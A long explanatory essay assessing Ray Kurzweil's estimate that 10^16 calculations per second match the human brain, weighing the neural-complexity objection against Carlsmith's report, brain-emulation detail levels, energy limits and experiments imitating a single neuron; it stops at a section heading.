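# Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power and the neural-complexity objection

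## How Kurzweil reached 10^16 calculations per second

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is a book by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil about the future of computing, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. In its third chapter, he estimates that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to reproduce what a human brain does. He used this figure in forecasting human-level machine intelligence by 2029. Critics raise the neural-complexity objection. They argue that processes inside neurons and synapses also compute, so reproducing the brain would take far more computation than he estimates.

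People debating the estimate often conflate three questions: how much computing power it takes to copy a brain, how much it takes to match a brain's abilities by any means, and how far an error in the figure would move the forecast. Kurzweil estimated 10^19 calculations per second for the first and 10^16 for the second, and much of the argument depends on which number a critic has in mind.

Kurzweil assumes that a human brain has about 10^11 neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron's branches, called dendrites, receive signals and combine them. If the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. One neuron influences another through a junction called a synapse.

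Kurzweil measures computing speed in calculations per second (cps), a loose unit that he treats as roughly equal to an ordinary computer's instructions per second. Later writers prefer floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on decimal numbers. The two units agree to within a factor of ten or so, which is close enough here because the estimates differ by many factors of ten.

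Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second is for a functional simulation of the brain, which is software that achieves what brain regions achieve without modelling each neuron. An emulation, by contrast, copies the parts and their interactions closely enough to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour. Kurzweil's example of the functional approach is an artificial pancreas, which measures glucose and releases insulin without simulating each cell of the organ. He thinks functional simulation is enough to recreate human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence.

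### Three regions, scaled up

Kurzweil takes a part of the brain whose job existing software can already do and notes how much computing the software needs. He then divides that amount by the part's share of the brain. He does this three times.

Kurzweil takes one estimate from the roboticist Hans Moravec's analysis of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain, and each signals whether there is an edge or motion in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the rate at about ten images a second, which makes 10^7 edge and motion detections per second. His robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina requires 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Kurzweil takes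 the tissue responsible to weigh 0.02 grams and the brain to weigh 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec had scaled by volume, with a ratio of 100,000, and got the same answer.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, handled chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. He argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but there is no independent evidence for that fraction. A thousandth sounds about as plausible, and would put the brain at 3 × 10^15 instructions per second.

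For hearing, Kurzweil turns to Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software imitating parts of the human auditory system. One of its tasks is to work out where a sound comes from, partly by measuring the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplies by a thousand and again gets 10^14. (Because the share is "at least" 0.1 percent, the multiplier is a maximum. A larger share would lower the result.)

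The remaining estimate uses a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to control movement. The simulation represented 10^4 neurons and needed 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. Multiplied by 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^15 cps.

Kurzweil's notes disclose business ties to two of his three sources. He invested in Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and sat on its board, and he advised Audience, the company Watts founded. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and Moravec had published his retina calculation years before Kurzweil's book came out. But they are a reason to want an independent check, especially on Watts's 10^11, which is his own assessment of what his software needs.

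### Where the 10^16 came from

The three results lie between 10^14 and 10^15. Kurzweil adopts 10^16, ten to a hundred times more, arguing that the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. He calls this figure conservative, and it is for his purposes, because a higher requirement pushes back his predicted dates.

He keeps a separate and much larger figure for "uploading" a particular person, with that person's knowledge, skills and personality. For this, he says, software may need to model individual neurons and portions of neurons, and so he counts parts:

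- 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each make 10^14 connections.
- A connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 transactions a second, or 2 × 10^16 in all. Kurzweil writes this as about 10^16.
- Each transaction takes about 10^3 calculations, to capture the ways in which signals on a dendrite combine into something other than their plain sum. The total is about 10^19 cps.

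The figure of 200 a second is the maximum rate that the reset time permits, not a measured average of how often neurons fire. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), uses 100 transactions a second in the same calculation and also reaches 10^19.

The neural-complexity objection is entirely about that last factor of a thousand, which Kurzweil justifies in note 41 of the chapter. He quotes a private message from the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who compares a neuron to a chip with thousands of logic gates rather than a single threshold element. He also cites two 1987 publications by Poggio and Christof Koch, and mentions a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that was building a cell-level model of a small piece of visual cortex. From reviews of such models, he concludes that 10^3 calculations per transaction is a reasonable upper bound and that most simulations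 use considerably less. The note does not show a calculation of the 10^3 figure. Still, the figure is not low by the standard of Poggio's comparison, since a thousand connections at a thousand calculations each give every neuron a million calculations per five-millisecond cycle.

Kurzweil had already accepted a version of the neural-complexity objection in 2005. He estimated that copying a person would take a thousand times as much computation as matching human abilities, because a copy has to include more neural detail. He kept his estimate for matching human abilities unchanged. A critic therefore has to show either that the true factor is much larger than a thousand or that software without this detail cannot match human abilities.

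Kurzweil had based estimates on the number of connections in the brain before his 2005 book. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reached that figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The same figure appears in his interview *The Singularity*, from about the same time. These estimates assumed one calculation per synaptic event. In 2005 Kurzweil rounded the product down to 10^16 and used it as the number of synaptic transactions per second, which he multiplied by a thousand calculations per transaction to get 10^19. His main estimate that year, for functional simulation, was 10^16 calculations per second, within a factor of two of the earlier figure.

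It seems likely that Kurzweil had the number first and added the regional estimates later as support. He doesn't say so, and his stated reason, a margin for early-stage science, would also lead to 10^16. The dates in his forecasts are only weak evidence that the number came first. The 2005 appendix halves the 2001 essay's brain figure but keeps its dates for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000 (2023) and at one cent (2037). Both texts use the same growth formula, which puts the $1,000 date at about 2023.8 for 2 × 10^16 cps and 2022.9 for 10^16, so halving the figure changes the dates by less than a year.

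The arithmetic is better evidence of what Kurzweil's figure measures, which determines whether the objection applies. If 10^16 is the computation per second needed by software that does a brain's job, plus a margin, then the complexity of dendrites is no objection to it, just as the complexity of islet cells is no objection to an artificial pancreas. If it is instead a count of synaptic events at one calculation each, the objection applies directly, because the critics deny that a synaptic event is equivalent to one calculation.

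The older figure also uses a different unit. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil counted "neural net connection calculations", which he estimated to need at most a hundredth of the resources of a conventional processor's calculations. Moravec's 100 instructions per edge are conventional ones, so the older figure is not directly comparable with the regional estimates of 2005.

### Does the agreement corroborate the estimates?

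Kurzweil argues that because different ways of making the estimate give similar answers, the approach is sound and the answers are in the right range. That would be a good argument if the three estimates were independent and scaled by the same measure, but he scales the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons.

The most thorough examination of this kind of scaling is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. He scaled Moravec's figure of 10^9 for the retina in several ways. He did the same with two newer models of retinal cells, described below, which imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

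| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10^9 | Whole brain, from the newer models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

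Scaling the retina by neuron count, as Kurzweil does for his other two regions, gives a whole-brain estimate of 10^12 to 10^13 calculations per second. The estimates from sound localisation and the cerebellum stay at 10^14 and 10^15. The three therefore differ by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, which removes most of the agreement that was supposed to corroborate them.

Moravec preferred mass and volume, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can replace a few large neurons with many small ones using about the same material and energy. Anders Sandberg, who has written at length on brain emulation, objected that tissues differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair measure, and preferred to count neurons. The retina's mass is also uncertain. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the whole retina at 0.4 grams, twenty times the weight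 Kurzweil assigns to its image-processing part. Sarpeshkar's figure produces the low end of the first row.

Scaling up from the cerebellum raises the same problem in reverse. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, some 80 percent of the brain's total, but it has only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 percent of its energy. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Multiplying the computation of one cerebellar neuron by 10^11 means assuming that a neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, needs no more. If we scale by mass instead, the whole cerebellum needs about 7 × 10^14 cps at 10^4 cps per neuron, and if that is a tenth of the brain's computation, the brain needs about 7 × 10^15 cps. This is close to Kurzweil's 10^16 and partly justifies his margin. The choice of scaling method alone can therefore change the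 estimate by roughly a factor of ten.

### What the software left out

A worse problem than the choice of yardstick is that the method requires software that does everything the tissue does, or at least a good idea of what the software leaves out.

Kurzweil says in his notes that Moravec's programs, although developed without reference to biology, recreate what this part of the retina does. Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith's examples include anticipating the motion of objects, signaling when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapting to light levels that vary enormously over a day, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

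Newer models give some idea of how much computation the rest might need. A three-layer neural network trained to predict how salamander retinal cells respond to natural scenes achieved a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. A different kind of network captured about 80 percent of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per output cell, while Moravec's figure comes to 1,000 instructions per second per cell. For a million cells, Moravec's total is 10^9 instructions per second, and the networks would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s.

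Carlsmith rightly treats the gap of four or five orders of magnitude as weak evidence for the critics. Nobody had tried to make the networks small, so their size may reflect convenience more than any complexity in the retina. It is also unclear how the required computation grows when one network serves many cells. And predicting a cell's exact spikes is harder than extracting the information that the rest of the brain uses. He points out that a program able to sort full-colour photographs into a thousand categories ran on about 10^10 FLOP/s, and such a program surely covers some of what the retina does, along with much that it doesn't. It would be odd if the few functions that Moravec omitted required ten thousand times as much computation as those he included.

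Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he called "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He meant it for efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time, so it doesn't show how much computing power it would take to copy a brain cell by cell.

These regions may not be typical of the brain. The retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain does. It is specialised for one set of tasks, its cells have fewer connections, and signals run mostly one way through it, whereas the cortex is full of loops. These differences suggest that the retina is a poor sample, though not obviously one that does less computing than average tissue. Moravec thought that evolution had optimised it to do more computing per gram, and several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic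 to scaling up from it. Sound localisation may also be unusually demanding. Carlsmith notes that neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, about a hundredth of the length of a spike. If human hearing relies on similar precision, it may need more computation per neuron than most of what the brain does. The cerebellum, as Kurzweil himself says, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

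Kurzweil's estimates come from a biased sample of brain regions. Engineers can simulate a region's function only once they know what it is, and they learned this first for the regions whose functions were easiest to describe. People wouldn't credit any of Kurzweil's three regions with language, planning or scientific reasoning. This bias probably makes the estimates too low. An opposite bias partly offsets it, because a working simulation shows only how much computing is enough, and a better program might do the same job with less.

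Carlsmith gives this method less weight than estimates built up from the brain's parts, which lead him to think 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He does so because he is unsure how much computation it would take to fully replicate the functions in question, because he is unsure what a region like the visual cortex is doing, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

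### Comparisons with trained networks

A more modern version of the calculation uses the visual cortex. In 2020 a neural network called EfficientNet-B2 could classify photographs about as accurately as people, using roughly 10^9 operations per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, holds between 0.3 and 3 percent of the brain's neurons. If V1 did nothing but classify images, and if the network equalled it, scaling up to the whole brain would give between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, far below any of Kurzweil's numbers.

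Neither condition holds. A mouse's movements predict activity in its V1. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, what the animal was looking at explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. People also recognise many more than a thousand kinds of thing, and they cope better with altered or unfamiliar images than networks of that generation did. If only a hundredth of V1's capacity goes into this kind of classification, the estimate rises a hundredfold, to between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it can't be worked out from the brain's anatomy because no patch of cortex does only this job.

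Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, addressed that unknown fraction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He considers a machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s). He finds what fraction of the machine an AI system needs to do a narrow task at a human pace, then compares it with his estimate of the fraction of the brain's resources used for the nearest equivalent task. If a task took a thousandth of the machine and a hundredth of the brain, the machine would have ten times the brain's capacity. He repeated this for several tasks, and the results agreed. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of such estimates, quotes his conclusion that machines of this size "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". That puts the requirement below 10^15 FLOP/s, in line with Kurzweil's regional estimates and below the 10^16 he adopted.

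Drexler's method improves on Kurzweil's 2005 estimate in two respects. Drexler used systems that had learned their tasks and performed them at roughly human level, whereas Moravec had to extrapolate from hand-written edge detectors. Drexler also judged the brain's share by how much neural activity a task might plausibly draw on, which avoids the dispute over whether to measure it by mass or by number of neurons. The share is still a judgement, however, and Drexler treated it as uncertain and ambiguous but bounded. If the guessed share is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate is too. If he erred in the same direction for every task, his comparisons could agree with one another and still be wrong.

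## Estimates from the brain's parts: synapses, ion channels and molecules

In his book, Kurzweil answers two critics who state the neural-complexity objection in terms of chemistry. Thomas Ray, a zoologist who also works on evolutionary algorithms, argues that structure and function in the brain are inseparable. Blood vessels keep the brain alive, but they also deliver hormones that carry chemical information. A neuron's membrane holds the cell together and also carries electrical signals along its surface. Ray concludes that because life support "cannot be separated from the handling of information", a metal machine could never exactly copy what a brain does.

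The neuroscientist Anthony Bell points out that molecular processes control how strongly a neuron responds to incoming spikes, how readily it fires, which patterns of spikes it can produce and whether new synapses form. Local electric fields and the gas nitric oxide also act on many cells at once. Bell grants that it would be ludicrous to call any single molecular event essential. But if every cell uses such events all the time, he says, a neuron is nothing like a logic gate. He argues that anyone who honestly studies ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, would have to "reject the neuron level as a separate computing level".

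Ray and Bell mix the claim that the brain is hard to understand with the claim that simulating it takes a lot of computation. In the passages Kurzweil answers, neither estimates how much extra computation is needed.

A system can be hard to understand and still need little computing power. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment by the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording on the 6502, an old microprocessor that ran games such as Donkey Kong. They applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, in which they could observe and alter anything, and the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. Yet the original chip ran at only about a million cycles per second, and any modern phone could do its job.

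### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil's main reply is that a functional copy can leave out detail, as an artificial pancreas does by not copying individual cells. He says engineers need to copy only how a neuron handles information, not its digestion. Hormones carry very little information, so a program can treat their levels as settings that adjust many synapses together. The copy also only has to be close enough for its purpose, such as convincing the judge in a Turing test, who tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

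This answers the question of how much computing power is needed better than the question of whether we understand the brain well enough. The designer of an artificial pancreas knows what the organ has to do, but nobody can specify this for most of the cortex. One of the clearest lessons Carlsmith took from his interviews was that neuroscientists know little about the tasks most circuits perform, especially circuits far from the senses and muscles.

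Kurzweil's reply to Bell also fits poorly with his own estimate. He says that simulations of brain regions use realistic mathematical models of neurons rather than the crude ones Bell criticizes. But Moravec's edge detectors, one of the three bases for the 10^16 figure, don't model neurons.

He also appeals to the genome, which holds 800 million bytes. He thinks it would compress to between 30 and 100 million because so much of it repeats, and perhaps two thirds of that describes the brain. Ray had compared the brain to billions of lines of code, a figure Kurzweil considers far too high. He says a few genes are enough to specify the cerebellum's repeating pattern, with some random variation in each copy. He compares this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure produced by repeating one short formula, Z = Z² + C.

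A short description limits how much design someone has to work out, but not how much computation the result requires. To draw the Mandelbrot set, for example, a computer applies one formula repeatedly to every point in the image. A million points with up to a thousand repetitions each can take a billion applications, and a sharper image takes more, while the formula stays the same length. Likewise, a 50-million-byte genome is just as compatible with a brain that needs 10^24 calculations per second as with one that needs 10^14.

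The genome also doesn't contain all the information in an adult brain. Kurzweil estimates that the data on the brain's connections alone are a million times the information in the genome, and he attributes the difference to randomness and experience. A machine built from the genome's short set of instructions would need that experience too, and in machine learning, learning from experience takes computation. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its training took about 10^19.

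In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked the genome argument in a blog post titled *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. He was responding to a news report of a talk in which Kurzweil had used the genome's size to estimate how much code a simulated brain would need. Myers wrote that the genome encodes proteins, not a program for the brain. The brain grows out of the proteins' interactions in developing cells, which nobody can work out from the sequence. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and had cited it only to show how much design information there is. This answers the objection to his method, but the genome works only inside a living cell that can already carry out its instructions, so its length probably understates the design information too.

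### What it would cost to emulate a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for scanning a particular brain and running a software model of it. An emulator needs a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of what a patch of cortex is for. Working without such a theory takes more computation, because someone who doesn't know what the parts are for can't tell which ones to leave out.

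The estimated amount of computation depends on how small the modeled parts are. Sandberg and Bostrom ordered the possibilities by level of detail, and the table below shows some of these levels. The last column gives the computation per neuron, assuming 10^11 neurons.

| Level | What the software tracks | FLOP/s for a brain | FLOP/s per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 10^4 |
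| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and the strength of each synapse | 10^18 | 10^7 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents in many small sections of each neuron | 10^22 | 10^11 |
| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^14 |
| Protein complexes | The states of assemblies of proteins | 10^27 | 10^16 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 | 10^32 |

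Each figure is roughly the number of parts times the operations needed to update a part times the number of updates per second. Carlsmith considers the results very rough. He points out that the inputs for the spiking network (10^15 parts, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.

Two standard models of a single neuron show how the factors build up. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of ions through the membrane, needs 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond. This is about 90 times as many operations per second, a factor of nine for the extra work in each step and a factor of ten for the shorter steps. The total is still only about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, because the model treats the whole cell as a single compartment with one voltage.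 The table's figure of 10^11 is 100,000 times higher, and dividing each neuron into thousands of compartments would account for most of the difference. Including chemistry adds more variables to every compartment. The most detailed models represent individual molecules and need extremely short time steps.

The level of detail simulated can affect an estimate more than any other point of disagreement. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, has estimated that a very detailed simulation of the human brain would require 10^18 FLOP/s and a molecular one about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

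Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Carlsmith reports that the consensus in an informal poll there seemed to be that emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which corresponds to between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 10^19 for copying a person is near the bottom of this range. The poll is weak evidence because the range covers seven orders of magnitude and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

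The brain's noise gives some reason not to emulate it at the lowest levels. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two copies diverge, so no emulation could follow a particular brain's exact path for long. But a real brain keeps working despite many random disturbances, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulator could then leave out molecular detail whose effects are lost in that noise. Bell would reply that some of this detail is systematic, and nobody has shown how much.

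The roundworm *C. elegans* is a useful test case because it has only 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no simulation yet behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power is very unlikely to be the reason. At the metabolome level's 10^14 FLOP/s per neuron, the worm would need about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do in 2020. Scientists still don't know enough about the nervous system's parts and how they behave. The worm therefore supports the critics' view that brains are difficult to simulate, but it is very little evidence of how much computing power a simulation needs. The lack of a faithful simulation also means that nobody has shown simple neuron models to be adequate for even the smallest nervous systems.

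### Counting the signals between cells

Carlsmith is interested in matching the brain's abilities by any means, not in copying a brain. He uses four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method scales up from software that does the job of one region, as Kurzweil did.
- The limit method draws an upper bound from the brain's energy use.
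- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around, and infers computing power from that.

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which can be used to answer Bell directly. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore ignore the molecules that produce them, or replace them with something simpler. Bell may be right that molecules do the computing, but it doesn't follow that software has to represent them, unless the relation between a neuron's inputs and outputs is itself very complicated.

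Estimates based on synapses start with the number of spikes that arrive at them. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. The rate is low because spikes take a lot of energy. One study of the cortex's energy supply estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and found that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Replacing Kurzweil's 200 spikes per second with these rates lowers his estimate for copying a person from 10^19 to between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations per second, even with a thousand calculations for every spike that arrives.

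In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's high estimate allows 100 operations, which covers a published figure of 40 for modelling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over time and leaves some room for whatever else the simple model misses. Synaptic transmission then comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

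A model also has to compute whether each neuron fires. This could add substantially to the total, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because the model may have to check every neuron at every time step whether or not a spike has arrived. The simple units of artificial neural networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, would require 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Izhikevich's model would require about 10^15 and the Hodgkin–Huxley model about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley figure is higher than necessary, and he expects that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

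Learning is the least certain part. Under the simplest rules, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on either side of it, which takes perhaps three to five operations per update. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Another model gives each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones, and may multiply the computation by 2 to 30. A number of the experts he consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, which again gives at most 10^17 operations per second.

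All three components have an upper estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith's overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The agreement between the components means little because, as he says, he didn't analyse them independently. He began with one operation per spike and observed that allowing 10 to 100 times as many would cover many complications.

The range also depends on how often synapses are assumed to need computation, regardless of molecular detail. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every step, and with one-millisecond steps these updates alone take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. This difference explains most of the gap between his lower figures and the 10^18 on the emulation ladder, since both describe spiking neurons joined by synapses. Carlsmith treats writing software that skips idle synapses as an engineering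 problem, which seems right provided that nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes.

### Slow chemicals, fields and blood

Ray's hormones and most of Bell's list belong to what Carlsmith calls other signalling mechanisms. He accepts that some of them matter to behaviour. He asks whether including them would add much computation, and looks at how fast they act, how precisely they are targeted and how often they occur.

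Neuropeptides, which are large signalling molecules, are imprecise, slow and infrequently released. They drift through the space between cells and act on whole populations of neurons. Nearly all of them work through receptors whose effects begin slowly and can last for minutes. At one type of nerve ending, it may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet. A slow signal that reaches thousands of cells at once needs few updates, and Kurzweil makes the same point about hormones.

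Electric fields shift a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while it typically takes a shift of about 15 millivolts to make a resting neuron fire. Blood flow responds within hundreds of milliseconds, but only at the scale of a cluster of cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

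The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that the chemistry inside cells performs roughly 10^6 "computations" per second per neuron, which would be 10^17 per second for the brain. These computations may not be equivalent to FLOPs, but the figure is no higher than the top of Carlsmith's range.

None of this is conclusive. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that slow and fast processes interact, and that researchers treat them separately partly because of the limits of experiments and models. If software had to update every slow variable as often as the fastest one, the reduction in computation would disappear. Carlsmith is also unsure about electrical synapses, direct connections that may need updating at every step. He ultimately relies on most neuroscientists' view that these mechanisms are secondary, but concedes that this view could reflect what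 their instruments can measure.

### A ceiling from the energy supply

Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith also has to assume that the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, or uses at least as much energy as erasing one, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that step. Neither assumption is a law of physics. In principle, a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by making its steps reversible. Michael Frank, who specializes in reversible computing, thought it possible that some processes in the brain come close to this. But reversible hardware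 has to waste almost no energy, and the brain wastes a great deal. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT to pass on roughly one bit.

If the ceiling holds, the estimates for the lower half of the emulation ladder exceed it. An emulator running at 10^25 FLOP/s would perform more than a thousand operations for every bit the brain could erase. Such a figure measures the computing needed to imitate the brain's physics on hardware unlike it, which can be far more than the computing the physics accomplishes. Carlsmith shows the same effect in computer chips. A V100, a graphics processor in wide use when he wrote, has 2 × 10^10 transistors switching at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but it delivers 10^14. When enthusiasts simulated the 6502 chip transistor by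 transistor, the host computer needed about a million cycles for each cycle of the 6502.

The communication method yields 10^14 FLOP/s or less from a comparison with the V100, and 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from one with supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check the inputs and gives these results little weight.

### "Enough" and "required"

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 percent.

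The two judgements are of different kinds. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only example is an old bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but the minimum may be far lower, and studying the old bridge won't show how much lower. Similarly, a successful model of the brain at some level of detail would show that the computing power it uses is enough, but not that a more efficient program would need as much. There are hints that even modelling single neurons is more detailed than necessary. In some recordings, about ten variables describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

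Kurzweil also claims that 10^16 is enough, and anyone who accepts Carlsmith's first judgement has to think this at least as likely as 10^15 being enough. A list of things that neurons do can't refute the claim by itself.

The experts disagreed, and Carlsmith suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on where each expert places the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more is necessary. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, starts from the biology. He thinks it is still unclear how much the biology can be simplified, and that estimates should assume the worst case until this is known. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, observed that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying.

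Kording suspects that the brain learns by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, so learning would then take more computation. Jonas thought that active processing in the dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation required by a model in which a neuron simply sums its inputs. That increase would raise Carlsmith's simplest estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s to between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

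## Experiments on how much one neuron computes

Jonas's guess that active dendrites add one to five orders of magnitude covers too wide a range to rule out many estimates. One way to narrow the range is to train an artificial neural network to imitate a single neuron and see how large the network has to be. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London did this for a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest and most complex types of neuron in the cortex.

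### The imitation

The cell was itself a detailed simulation, which other neuroscientists had published in 2011. It includes 12 kinds of ion channel and divides the dendrites into 639 compartments, each with its own voltage. Beniaguev and colleagues gave every compartment one excitatory synapse, which pushes the cell towards firing, and one inhibitory synapse, which holds it back, for a total of 1,278 inputs. They fed these inputs random spikes at constantly changing rates. At the upper end, the input matched that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The cell fired about once a second.

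For every millisecond, the artificial network had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired, given only the recent input spikes. Ordinary fully connected networks failed at this. A temporally convolutional network, which slides the same learned filters along the record of recent activity, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each. The final version in the journal *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the requirement at five to eight layers. Beniaguev had expected three or four, he told Quanta Magazine in *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*

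The seven-layer network explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911, which is the probability that it rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without. Quanta Magazine describes this as 99 percent accuracy, which can mislead because the cell is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 percent of the time. At the threshold the researchers chose, the network wrongly marks 0.2 percent of silent milliseconds as spikes, or about two a second, which is twice the cell's firing rate. Some of these are probably real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, but the network still imitates the cell closely rather than exactly.

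### Why NMDA receptors matter

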